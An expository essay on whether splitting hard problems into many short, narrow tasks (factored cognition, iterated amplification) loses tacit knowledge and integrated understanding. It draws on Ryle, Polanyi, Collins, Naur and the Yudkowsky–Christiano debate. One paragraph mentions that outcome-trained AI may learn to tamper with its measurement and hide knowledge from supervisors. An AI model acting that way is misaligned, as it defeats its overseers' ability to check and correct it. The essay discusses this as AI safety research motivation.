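# Tacit Knowledge and Integrated Understanding When Work Is Split into Narrow Tasks

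## What is divided, what can be lost, and why anyone would divide it

Tacit knowledge is what a person can use in action or judgment but has not put, or cannot put, into words. Integrated understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a problem relate to one another, beyond knowledge of each part. An expert who spends months on a hard problem uses both, usually without noticing. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm, have proposed splitting a problem into small tasks, giving each task to a worker who sees only a short text and stops after a few minutes, and assembling the solution from what the workers write. Workers would have little opportunity to use tacit knowledge or integrated understanding, and how much insight this method can produce is an open question.

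### Many short-lived workers

People have long divided work finely. *Break It Down*, by Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, gives the example of ranking a large set of photographs. Ranking them all at once is hard, but anyone can compare two at a time in spare moments, and enough comparisons produce a ranking. Ought, a non-profit research organization, wanted to know whether thinking in general, including the thinking behind mathematics or policy, could be divided the same way. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes the aim as solving difficult problems through "small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who do not know the big picture.

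Such an agent is a bounded worker, meaning a person or one running instance of an AI model that works briefly, sees only a short context and keeps no memory afterwards. In Ought's design, the worker opens a page with a question and can answer it, write notes, or ask subquestions. The subquestions go to other workers, who see only what the subquestion passes on from the first worker's page and may split their own questions further, forming a tree. The interface between two workers is everything one receives from the other (the question, the answer and any notes). A message can point to a long document instead of containing it, so the interface need not be small, but the workers have no other channel. A handoff is the point where one worker stops and another continues from the written record.

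Factored cognition means solving an intellectual task by splitting it repeatedly into small, self-contained, readable subtasks. The strong form of the Factored Cognition Hypothesis is that any cognitive task, however long it would take one person, can be solved by splitting it into self-contained subtasks of about ten minutes each. Most of the difficulty is in making the subtasks self-contained, which means that someone can solve each one without knowing what it is for. A worker on one piece of a hard physics problem never sees the whole problem and need not know that it is physics. The piece might be an integral to evaluate, or two paragraphs to check for a contradiction. An ordinary company also divides its work, but an employee who machines one part of an engine knows that the firm makes cars, and can go and ask someone when a drawing looks odd.

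Ought illustrates the idea with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes at a computer with 100 assistants, each a very fast copy of you with its own fifteen minutes. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, there are 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of thought, which is more than a year of full-time work. One further layer brings the total to over a century. Total effort is therefore plentiful, but no worker gets more than fifteen minutes. A newcomer could not learn enough in that time to answer Ought's example question, which is about field theories in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. If the hypothesis is right, enough newcomers with fifteen minutes each can substitute for a physicist's years of learning the subject.

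People concerned with AI safety are drawn to dividing work because it limits each worker. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways of supervising a machine. The first is to score its final results and adjust it until the scores rise. In a capable system, this eventually rewards anything that raises the score, including tampering with the measurement. The second is to make every step small enough for a person to understand and to judge the steps themselves, which also works for questions whose outcome is thirty years away. Ought adds that a component with little computation and memory has less room to hide extensive knowledge from its supervisors, so many weak workers may be safer than one powerful reasoner. Ought also grants that training a whole system on final results could almost always do better on any single metric.

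### Two different losses

A baker presses a piece of dough with a finger and knows that it needs another three minutes. Asked how, the baker might say that good dough feels smooth and springs back. That is true but not much use to someone who has never handled dough, because it doesn't specify how smooth the dough should be or how fast it should spring back. Flour differs from bag to bag, and the baker adjusts without consulting a rule. Suppose the baking is now split among bounded workers. One kneads for ten minutes, writes "smooth, slightly sticky" and leaves. The next has to decide from those words whether to keep kneading, but the note doesn't convey what the first worker felt. A less obvious problem is that no bounded worker stays long enough to develop a feel for dough, which comes from making a great many loaves.

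Written instructions often succeed, even though they can leave out skill that the task requires. Nonaka and Takeuchi argued in 1995 that a home bread-making machine and its manual captured a master baker's tacit knowledge. Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested this claim in *The bread-making machine* by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the actions involved. They concluded that the machine mimics the mechanical side of just a few of the baker's actions, and that the people around it supply much of what else the bread needs. Similarly, a note between workers can succeed because its reader already has the skill it leaves out, and a reader without that skill does worse with the same note.

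Integrated understanding can be lost even when every relevant fact is in writing. Suppose a footbridge's supports can bear 10 tonnes. Whoever splits up the job asks one worker for a deck that weighs under 6 tonnes and another for fittings (railings, lamps, drains) that weigh under 5. The deck weighs 5.8 tonnes and the fittings 4.9. Both pass their checks, but together they weigh 10.7 tonnes and overload the supports. Neither worker made a mistake or lacked any skill. The fault lies in how the job was split, because the two limits allow a total of almost 11 tonnes, and only someone who compared both limits with the supports' capacity could have noticed.

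This slip is easy to fix, either by setting limits of 5.5 and 4.5 or by adding a task to sum the two weights. But both fixes require someone who already knows that the deck and the fittings rest on the same supports. It is harder to catch interactions that no one has thought to name. Suppose the deck worker saves weight by using aluminum, the fittings worker chooses steel bolts, and the bridge stands by the sea, where aluminum corrodes faster in contact with steel. No one's task mentioned metals. Setting a task for every pair of parts would take 190 tasks for a design with twenty parts. There are also 1,140 triples, and any of these pairs or triples might interact through weight, corrosion, heat or something not yet on the list. An engineer who has the whole design in mind is usually bothered by the bolts when she looks at them, without working through such a list.

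Philosophers draw a similar distinction between knowing and understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains that a person can know a single fact in isolation, such as that it is raining, without knowing why or when it will stop. Understanding involves seeing how facts are connected. For the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, to understand a subject is to "grasp explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". By that standard, nobody working on the footbridge understands it, although each worker knows a weight. The entry also treats a good map as a vehicle of understanding because it lets people grasp how streets and landmarks are positioned relative to one another. A single sheet listing every load on the supports could do the same for the bridge, provided somebody read the whole sheet.

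A remedy for one of these losses may not remedy the other. An engineer with thirty years of experience will design a better deck, but it may still weigh 5.8 tonnes and will still pass its check. The shared load sheet shows the 10.7 at once, but no one will learn from it how to tell when dough is ready. Longer shifts let a worker develop a feel for one part of the job but don't show them the other parts.

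Tacit knowledge and integrated understanding overlap in practice. An engineer's sense that two parts will clash is often a hunch she cannot fully explain, so she cannot record it on a load sheet. But the two require different evidence. If a laboratory cannot repeat a technique from its published description, the description probably leaves out tacit knowledge. If competent teams each deliver sound parts and the product fails where the parts meet, more skilled teams would probably not have prevented the failure.

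### Amplification and the overseer

Factored cognition is a way to organize work. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* to turn it into a way of training AI. Amplification makes a more capable system by letting an agent delegate subtasks to many copies of itself or of a weaker agent. The overseer is the person or model that splits the tasks and combines the answers, and so supplies the standard for training.

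In each round, the overseer $H$ receives a question $Q$ and poses a subquestion $Q_1$, which a copy of the current agent $X$ answers with $A_1$. After $k$ such exchanges, $H$ writes a final answer $A$. $X$ then trains on many pairs $(Q, A)$ to give directly the answers that $H$ and the copies reached together. At the start, $X$ answers at random and $H$ has to work out the answers alone. Soon $X$ learns to give the simple answers, $H$ uses those to answer slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns these in turn, so the answers it trains on stay slightly beyond what it can produce by itself.

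This works only if the overseer with several copies of $X$ does better than a single copy, though the margin can be small. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten agents together do 10 percent better than one, the agent still has something to learn from. A small gain in each round is a weaker requirement than the full hypothesis, but the gain has to recur each time the problems get harder, while the messages stay short.

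Christiano and colleagues also concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They reply that the agent need not keep the division, because it learns only from questions and final answers and may find its own way of treating the problem whole. This helps with efficiency but helps less with the bridge, because an agent trained on the answers of a team that approves 10.7 tonnes will learn to approve the same figure if training goes as intended.

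The paper's experiments used five toy problems that divide cleanly. In one of them, a fixed shuffle $\sigma$ reorders up to 64 items, and the agent must work out where item $x$ lands after many shuffles. Since $\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$, a question about $2k$ shuffles becomes two questions about $k$ shuffles. Whoever traces the item through the second half needs only its position at the halfway point, so a one-item message carries everything that matters. The agent learned these tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. But the overseer was a hand-written program throughout, and Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

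They illustrate those with a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. Copies of the agent estimate usefulness, cost and risks, each of which splits further, and the overseer weighs the results. In the network-security example in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a person divides the defense of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. This goes a step further by making integration a task of its own, which is the natural answer to the footbridge problem. It works only to the extent that the overseer knows which interactions to ask about and the reports keep the details those interactions depend on. A one-paragraph summary of server attacks may have dropped the one fact that makes a combined attack possible.

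### Five views

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this point with Paul Christiano in an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2018. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano had described people who live for one day and route questions to one another while nobody has any concept of the global picture. Yudkowsky could not see how understanding would arise from that. Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far cognitive work can be broken into parts, and he hoped they could settle the disagreement by testing concrete tasks.

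There are at least five positions on this. One is that skilled knowledge cannot be fully written down, so some of it stays with its owner however much information the interface lets through. Yudkowsky's doubt is close to a second view, that a breakthrough needs one mind holding the whole problem, and that no number of short-lived workers can replace it. Christiano bets that small explicit pieces of thinking are enough, provided that there are very many of them and that some go into working out how to divide the rest. Others think that written notes can serve as a reasoner's memory, so a long chain of short-lived workers with good notes may not differ much from one person who works on a problem for years. And some hold that a group can know what none of its members knows, so the workers and their load sheet might together understand the bridge even if no single worker does.

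## The view that skilled knowledge cannot be fully written down

Several thinkers have argued that a skill cannot be fully written down, however long the description and however willing the writer. A baker who writes "smooth, slightly sticky" for whoever kneads next leaves out most of what she knows about dough, and on this view a longer note would leave out less but still not capture everything. If this view is right, workers who communicate only by short texts may lose something at every handoff. But the arguments for it rule out different things, and some rule out less than they first seem to.

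### Ryle's regress

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's 1945 address to the Aristotelian Society, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946). Ryle attacked the doctrine that acting intelligently means first considering a rule or a truth about how to act and then acting on it. Suppose a chess player moves well only because she first considered a good maxim. She can do this considering well or badly, since she has to pick a maxim that fits the position. By the doctrine, picking well requires her to consider a further maxim about picking maxims, and so on without end, so she never moves a piece. Ryle compares this to borrowing, since no one could get a loan if no one had any money. At some point a person has to act intelligently without first considering a rule or truth.

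Ryle imagines a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player memorizes them all but may still play stupidly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or he may not see how to apply it. A maxim about when to use the others only gives him one more maxim to apply. Ryle takes a second example from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that too and still doesn't see it. No further premise will help, because he lacks the ability to infer a conclusion from premises.

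Hertzberg (2023) points out in *Acting Automatically* that following written instructions is itself a skill, which includes knowing what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skill needed instructions, following instructions would need them too.

Ryle thinks it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, so he does not conclude that skill can't be put into words. He cites cookbooks and Aristotle's logic as examples of principles that people extracted from practice. In his view, such rules belong to "manuals for novices". The regress shows that a text is useless to a reader with no skill at all, but it doesn't establish how much skill the reader needs, or that any particular part of baking can't be written down.

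The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes that philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct Ryle's regress argument. One objection is that a person can know a rule and be guided by it without first stopping to consider it. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, the argument does not count against the view that silent states of grasping a truth make an action intelligent. These points matter for theories of the mind, but they do little to show that written notes can convey skill. The regress applies better to a handoff than to a chess player's thinking, because a worker who receives instructions does have to read, consider and apply them, and can do each badly.

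### Clues and wholes

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, tried to explain why skilled people have such trouble describing what they do. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His explanation depends on two kinds of awareness. Someone reading a letter from a friend attends to what the friend means and relies on the words and handwriting to understand it. In Polanyi's terms, she is aware of the meaning focally and of the marks on the paper subsidiarily. People can usually say what they are attending to, but they are often unsure, or have no idea, what they are relying on.

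Polanyi adds that focusing wholly on a particular destroys its meaning, by which he means its bearing on the whole. A proofreader who checks a page letter by letter can reach the bottom without knowing what it was about, and a pianist who starts watching her own fingers may stumble. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) draws on Gestalt psychology, which found that people see the parts of a whole differently from the same parts in isolation. This makes it hard to capture a skill in a note. To describe the dough, the baker has to attend to how it feels under her finger, and what she then notices is not quite what she relied on when she judged the loaf.

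Polanyi's claim covers intellectual skills as well as manual ones. In a passage of *Personal Knowledge* (1958), quoted in Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he compares an anatomist exploring a body by dissection to a rat running a maze. He adds that skills of every kind, "muscular or intellectual", bring an understanding that their owners cannot put into words. If that holds for mathematics and policy, it applies to the problems that people hope to divide among bounded workers.

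His most famous example, the bicycle, is less helpful to him. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance. Yet as Collins points out, Polanyi himself states the rule three pages after saying this. A rider who is tipping over at an angle $\alpha$ while moving at speed $v$ must steer toward the side she is falling to, along a curve whose radius $r$ satisfies

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

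A cyclist who doubles their speed while leaning at the same angle must follow a curve four times as wide. This rule fits on one line, but nobody learns to ride by reading it. The example supports the claim that nobody can use the written rule, but not the claim that nobody can write it down.

Collins gives another example of knowledge that the performer struggles to write down but others do not. Skilled touch typists often cannot write out the keyboard layout from memory, but anyone else can copy it from the keys in a minute. Attention can also improve a performance rather than spoil it. Collins observes that speakers say a tongue twister better when they attend to each word, and he suspects the same is true of competitive high diving. Polanyi gives a good reason to expect experts to write poor notes about their own skill, but he doesn't show that a patient observer with a camera would do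 as badly.

### Secrets, bodies and communities

Harry Collins is a sociologist known for studying how scientists learn from one another to build lasers. He sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds, relational, somatic and collective, according to what stops people from making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for reasons unrelated to the nature of the skill. A Japanese potter may guard his techniques and expect the apprentice to steal them by watching. More often, the speaker misjudges what the hearer doesn't know. A longer message will convey any single piece of such knowledge, because the two people already share enough background. Collins tells a joke about a pub where the regulars know one another's funny stories so well that they call out a number and everybody laughs, whereas a stranger would need to hear the whole story. Asking a better question can also work, since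 the person who is stuck usually knows roughly where the difficulty lies.

Questions don't uncover a detail when neither person knows it matters. Someone finds a method that works, never has a reason to change it, and never thinks to mention it. A newcomer who works alongside them may copy the habit without either of them noticing. Collins concludes that people can make any one piece of relational knowledge explicit but never all of it at once, because no writer can list everything that every reader might not know. Among bounded workers, the writer of a note has also often stopped work by the time its reader gets stuck, so the question goes to someone else, who may not know the answer.

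Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain, as with balancing a bicycle or typing by touch. A longer message or a better question is not enough for a human learner, because she cannot work through Polanyi's formula before she falls. She needs practice, which changes her nerves and muscles. Collins thinks this reflects the limits of human bodies more than the nature of the knowledge. On a small asteroid with almost no gravity, a bicycle would topple so slowly that the rider could look up the rule in a booklet and steer by it. A fast enough machine could use the rule on Earth, so written instructions that don't help a person may be enough for a program.

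Chess offers some evidence that a great many explicit steps can replace an expert's feel. Grandmasters win mostly by seeing patterns that they cannot fully explain, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that no computer would beat one. IBM's Deep Blue did so by calculating a few moves further ahead than a human can, with some rules of thumb to narrow the search, and it did not need to see the board as a grandmaster does. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and few research problems have either.

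Collective tacit knowledge is what people have by taking part in a community. Balancing a bicycle is much the same everywhere, but riding one in traffic is different in Amsterdam and in Delhi, and the customs change. To show why no message could be long enough to convey this knowledge, Collins imagines a table of every sensible question and answer in English that fits within 200 characters. With about 100 characters on a keyboard, there are $100^{200} = 10^{400}$ strings to sort through, so nobody could compile it. Even a finished table would capture the language at only one moment. One compiled in the 1940s would sound odd now, and a current one would still contain answers about brands of mayonnaise in the week after a nuclear war. A person could keep it up to date, but then that person would be supplying the social knowledge. Asking a good question settles only one case, and the next may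 differ, so for Collins nothing short of continued participation is enough.

However, participation can consist largely of talk. Collins spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without contributing to their experiments, and he passed as one of them in an "imitation game" test. He calls this interactional expertise. His example weakens the claim that such knowledge requires shared physical work, but he had years of conversation, far more than a worker gets from a ten-minute task with a page of notes.

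Collins also held in 2010 that only humans can absorb social rules from the society around them. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, he stressed that collective knowledge resists explanation only "as far as we can foresee". The 2010 claim now looks dated, because language models have since learned a great deal about social usage from text, including how to read the kind of scrambled paragraph he set as a challenge for artificial intelligence. His point about frozen moments applies to them in a milder form, since a model's knowledge of current usage stops with its training text unless someone supplies newer material.

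Collins says in the same reply that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person learning them. Baking, for example, requires both a trained hand and the collective knowledge to judge how uneven a loaf can be and still be acceptable. When a written note fails, its reader may be unable to tell whether she needed a fuller explanation or more experience in the trade.

### Is skill a kind of fact, or just expensive to record?

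In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) reject Ryle's distinction and argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* gives a simplified version of their account: Hannah knows how to cycle if and only if she knows, of some method, that she can cycle by it, and grasps that fact "under a practical mode of presentation".

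A person can know the same fact in different ways. Suppose a man glances at a shop mirror and sees that somebody's coat is on fire. He feels sorry for the stranger, then realizes that he is looking at himself. In one sense he knew the same fact all along, but he tears off the coat only once he knows it as a fact about himself. Stanley and Williamson hold that Hannah likewise knows, in a practical way, a fact that a spectator could know in another way.

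Critics doubt that this works. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that practical modes of presentation do not solve the problem that someone could apparently know that a certain way is a way to swim and still not know how to swim. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, says that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes the proposal as highly contested.

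This dispute matters less for bounded workers than one might expect. Suppose Stanley and Williamson are right and Hannah's skill is knowledge of a fact. A note can state the fact, but its reader also has to grasp it in the practical way. If people can do that only after practising on a bicycle, the note is no more useful than it would be on Ryle's account. Stanley and Williamson's theory would support the case for written handoffs only if reading could produce the practical grasp.

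Economists raise a more practical objection. On the approach taken in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000), much of what people call tacit is knowledge that they could write down but don't, because doing so costs more than it is worth. Collins's own example of an old warehouseman illustrates this. The man cannot list where everything is, but when shown a broken part he walks to the right shelf. His employer could replace him with numbered racks and a catalog. Suppose the catalog takes 500 hours to build and saves six minutes on each request. After 5,000 requests, it has saved as much time as it took to build. A warehouse that gets twenty requests a day would reach that point in about a year. One that gets two a week would probably never build a catalog, though its warehouseman knows his shelves in the same way.

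Cheap AI labor could change this calculation a good deal, because many copies of a model could draft a manual, test it on new readers and rewrite the passages that confused them. The expert's time would still be scarce, and she would still have to guess which details a later reader will need. The economists' argument also works best for relational knowledge. It works less well for a skill like cycling, because the cyclist already has the rule and spending more on the manual will not teach her to balance.

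### Getting skill to a worker without telling

Even if a skill cannot be put into words, a worker given a narrow task may already have it or be able to learn it in some way other than reading about it.

Neither condition has to hold. A bounded worker can be an expert. A master baker on a ten-minute shift can continue from the note "slightly sticky" because she needs it only to learn the state of this batch. Ought's newcomers to physics are the hardest case, and physicists with fifteen minutes each would need much less explanation.

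An AI model also starts each task with what it learned in training, even if it remembers nothing from the previous task. Training can pass on a skill that nobody has put into words. Collins mentions machines that learn to spray-paint chairs by recording a person's movements and playing them back. He groups neural networks with these machines because both can reproduce a result without anyone fully understanding the process. Once a network has a skill, its owner can copy it to a thousand workers, which a master cannot do with apprentices.

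Ryle writes that "knowledge-how cannot be built up by accumulation of pieces of knowledge-that", but also that people gain it through exercises guided by criticism and examples. A note can supply a little of this. Twenty photographs of dough, each marked ready or not ready, would probably teach a novice more than any adjective. But most skills take far more practice than fits into a short shift. A feel for a foreign language, for example, takes years of reading. Amplification provides this practice between shifts by training the agent on many questions and answers. The agent can then pick up whatever skill the answers show, but they are unlikely to show a skill that nobody on the team had.

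Some skill forms during the work itself. A researcher eight months into a problem has a feel for which approaches will stall and which odd results deserve a second look. Nobody had that feel when the project began, so it couldn't have been hired for or taught to a model through examples. A list of earlier results is a poor substitute. Ryle describes a man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, cannot work out how far it is from Oxford. Ryle compares the way he holds the fact to a museum having an exhibit, rather than a workshop having a tool. A worker who has ten minutes to learn to use a page of findings from a hundred earlier shifts may be in much the same position.

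## The view that a breakthrough needs one mind holding the whole problem

A researcher who has spent eight months on a problem has most of it in her head at once, so a result in one part can change what she does in another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others think hard inventions depend on this.

### Inventing a method that no worker understands

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something that a system of short-lived workers could not do. In 2018, Yudkowsky responded by asking how any number of workers could invent Hessian-free optimization if each knew arithmetic, was clever enough to understand algebra after a day's study, and stopped for good at the end of that day. The one-day limit came from Christiano's plan as Yudkowsky understood it. Training needs many examples of people at work, and nobody could collect enough if each example took a month.

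Hessian-free optimization is a way of training a neural network. A network has many adjustable weights, $\theta$, and a loss $L(\theta)$ that measures how badly it performs. The gradient $g$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, so the simplest method is to keep taking small steps downhill. This is slow in a long, narrow valley, where the steepest direction points mostly at the opposite wall. A better method also considers how the slope itself changes. That information is in the Hessian $H$, a table with one second derivative for every pair of weights. For a step $d$,

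$$L(\theta + d) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

and if the surface curves upward in every direction, the best step is the one that satisfies $Hd = -g$. Unfortunately, a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The way around this is that some equation solvers never need the table itself. They only need to multiply it by various lists of numbers $v$, and two gradients are enough to do that approximately:

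$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

for a small number $\epsilon$. The computer can therefore use the information in the Hessian without ever writing it down.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because it has no everyday counterpart. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubts that any metaphor would let someone without calculus use the method in an engineering design, or that such a person would think of the metaphor.

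Yudkowsky does not claim that the workers could never produce the method. People can carry out any computer program by hand if each of them follows simple rules for reading and changing symbols. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a man who speaks only English follows such rules and produces sensible replies in Chinese. In the same way, the workers could run a program that invents Hessian-free optimization, but the invention would then come from the program, which someone would have to supply. The workers' own intelligence would contribute almost nothing, and Yudkowsky argues that their good intentions would not either.

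Longer lives would help, and Yudkowsky grants that a civilization of long-lived Christianos would face less of this difficulty. Textbooks might help too, since a good one can teach calculus faster than its author learned it. But the workers in his example need the whole day to reach algebra. However many people improve the textbook, a reader who starts from arithmetic still has to learn everything the invention requires and have time left in the day to invent something. The example applies less well to workers who start out knowing calculus, as a current language model does. For them, the equivalent would be an idea that builds on concepts other workers came up with last month.

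Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. He could not use this task, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018. He thought he could test tasks that seemed even harder to him, but did not know what Yudkowsky would count as harder.

Yudkowsky also questioned how far a team can improve on its members. Christiano had offered the Go program AlphaGo as a model of amplification. Its network suggests moves, a search looks ahead and finds better ones, and the network then learns to suggest those directly. Yudkowsky replied that the rules of Go determine who won, which provides an outside check on whether play is improving. He imagined a network without such a check, whose moves get somewhat better when it runs for longer, up to a limit. Training a copy to reproduce the result of a longer run saves time but never gets past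 the limit. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expects people, even those with little time, to "eventually converge to good enough answers".

A person with unlimited time could learn calculus and might well invent the method. But Yudkowsky doubts the assumption in Christiano's second reply that ten thousand separate days of thought are equivalent to ten thousand days in a row.

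### One subproblem is enough

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth made the more general argument that a plan to make advanced AI safe by dividing all the work requires every part to be divisible, and then every part of those parts. A single subproblem that people cannot split without missing something crucial could ruin the plan. Wentworth accepts that people divide plenty of problems well, as on assembly lines and in competitive markets for interchangeable goods, but he considers such examples weak evidence that the plan will work. He is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that involves the physical world.

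Suppose, for illustration, that a plan depends on 100 subproblems and that each has an independent 99 percent chance of being divisible. The chance that all 100 are divisible is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. With 500 subproblems, it is under 1 percent. These figures are too pessimistic if researchers can find a way around a subproblem that can't be divided, or give it to one person for a year, though the second option abandons the limits on workers that made the plan attractive.

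Large organizations don't refute Wentworth either. A hundred people can do anything in a month that one person can, because they can give the whole task to one of them. Wentworth asks whether they could do it if no one did a large share of the work.

An engineer in the discussion agreed that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but in their experience the ten do it by constantly explaining things to one another, until each understands much of what the others are doing. The best fix for a laser problem might be a different algorithm, but someone who knows only about lasers will look for a better laser. Similarly, the best fix for a chip problem might be to notice that the customer needs something slightly different. The engineer expected such a project to collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth as much time on it.

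Wentworth expects a loss even when a problem is split between only two people. He thinks a business owner who was also a legal expert would usually write a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, and he says he has seen the same thing with product designers who can code. These are one person's impressions, and another participant attributed the loss to how little information two human brains can exchange, a limit AI systems may not share.

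### Would copies of one agent do better?

Wentworth's evidence comes mostly from human organizations, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubted that it applies to copies of one AI agent. People in a company want different things, even if most of them are trying to help. They are also expensive, so the company can spare only a few to coordinate the rest. Copies of one agent could share all their aims, and adding coordinators would be cheap. Wei Dai had studied how economists explain why large firms exist and why markets fail. Their models rely on people having different interests, and most of the inefficiencies in the models would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing.

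Wentworth had read the same kind of economics but reached a different conclusion. He thinks groups struggle in large part with credit assignment, which means working out how much each piece of work contributed to the result. This is difficult even when everyone is honest. If forty people build a product and it fails, they may not know which decision they should have made differently. He had worked at start-ups where about twenty people mostly shared an aim and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

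Another participant supported him with a story about a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another, but they often spent hours a week negotiating rules about takeout food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. This ended most of the negotiating. The price let each person see how much a risk affected the others, which goodwill alone had not done.

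Wei Dai replied that detailed and costly work may not matter when labor is free, and asked again why shared aims and unlimited labor would not be enough. Wei Dai is also skeptical of these schemes, but thought Wentworth was too confident that experience with human organizations settles the matter. Wentworth accepted one advantage that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had raised. A thousand copies of a model can all use an elaborate procedure that one copy has learned, whereas teaching it to a thousand people takes a thousand times as much effort as teaching it to one.

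Still, both workers on the overloaded footbridge wanted it to be sound, and labor that cost nothing would have helped only if someone had thought to add up the two weights.

### A compiler and its documents

Programming provides a more detailed case of skilled, cooperative people who had the facts in writing and still missed how those facts fit together. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, describes a group, A, that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular computer. A second group, B, needed a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer and decided to start from A's. Under a contract, A gave B the full annotated program, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

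B sent A its plans for the new features. In several major cases, B had not used facilities that the compiler already had and the documents discussed at length. It instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of A spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure, and B went on to build the compiler it wanted. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless. *Holding A Theory*, a personal essay, compares B's mistakes with the friction programmers experience when working with language models.

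Naur also describes the programmers who installed and repaired a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. They had worked on it full time for several years and could not think of any further document that would help them. Other programmers, who ran the system at particular sites, had its documentation and full guidance on its use, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group could solve easily.

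Naur concludes that programmers mainly produce a theory, and that the code and documents are secondary. He takes the word from Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can see when a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thinks nobody can reduce this sense of resemblance to rules, just as nobody can for the resemblance between faces or tunes. He holds that a theory has "no inherent division into parts" and that rebuilding one from documents alone is "strictly impossible".

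The compiler case doesn't establish that much. Group B failed to use the material it was free to read, even though it had far more time than a bounded worker gets. But this is one project, and Naur doesn't compare B with a team that had better documents. The people in group A also held their theory as a group, so the case doesn't show that a single mind has to hold everything. They corrected B by reading its proposals and answering them, which is roughly what an overseer does for workers who don't understand the whole problem. They could do this because they had built the original compiler. An overseer who is also a bounded worker lacks that experience.

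Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, had argued something similar in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He wanted every part of a system to reflect the same philosophy and strike the same balance between competing goals, a quality he called conceptual integrity. He thought such a design had to come from one mind or a very few that agree. Yet a large system needs many people to be ready on time, a dilemma Brooks calls "a cruel one" in a passage that appears in *Conceptual Integrity*. He would have one architect, or a few, decide what goes into the system while many others build it. *20th Anniversary Reflections* (Anderson, 2000) quotes Brooks as "more convinced than ever" two decades later.

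Richard Gabriel, another computer scientist, objects that Brooks gives too much credit to heroic single designers. According to *Gabriel vs Brooks*, he thinks Brooks underestimates their "sometimes hidden co-authors" and the influence of the thing they are designing.

Even if Brooks is right, his architect can leave most of the details to others. She has to keep in mind the choices that affect everything else, which might fit on a page, but she also has to know which choices those are.

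### Forty considerations, five at a time

A made-up example shows how much extra workers can achieve. Suppose a problem involves 40 considerations and each worker can see 5 of them. There are 780 pairs of considerations. A worker who sees 5 considerations sees 10 pairs, so covering every pair takes at least 78 workers. There are 9,880 triples, and 5 considerations also contain 10 triples, so covering every triple takes at least 988 workers. (The true minimum is higher in both cases, because some overlap is unavoidable.)

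These numbers are small next to the 10,101 workers in Ought's thought experiment. Shah estimates that 100 rounds of amplification, with two subquestions per agent, would approximate a bureaucracy of $2^{100}$ agents, which is far larger still. But if a difficulty arises only when six particular considerations coincide, no worker sees it directly. There are 3,838,380 sets of six, and adding workers doesn't let any single worker see a whole set.

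The workers may still be able to find the difficulty indirectly. Suppose the considerations are the weights of 40 parts, and the question is whether the parts are too heavy together. Eight workers add five weights each. Two more add four subtotals each, and an eleventh adds the two results. The answer depends on all 40 weights, although nobody has seen more than five numbers.

This works because a subtotal contains everything about its five weights that the question depends on. In general, let $x$ be what one worker has read and $y$ be everything else. A summary $s(x)$ is good enough for a question $f$ if there is some rule $g$ such that

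$$f(x, y) = g(s(x), y)$$

for every $x$ and $y$. For the total weight, $s(x)$ can be a sum. For corrosion between metals a sum is useless, and the summary has to mention the metals.

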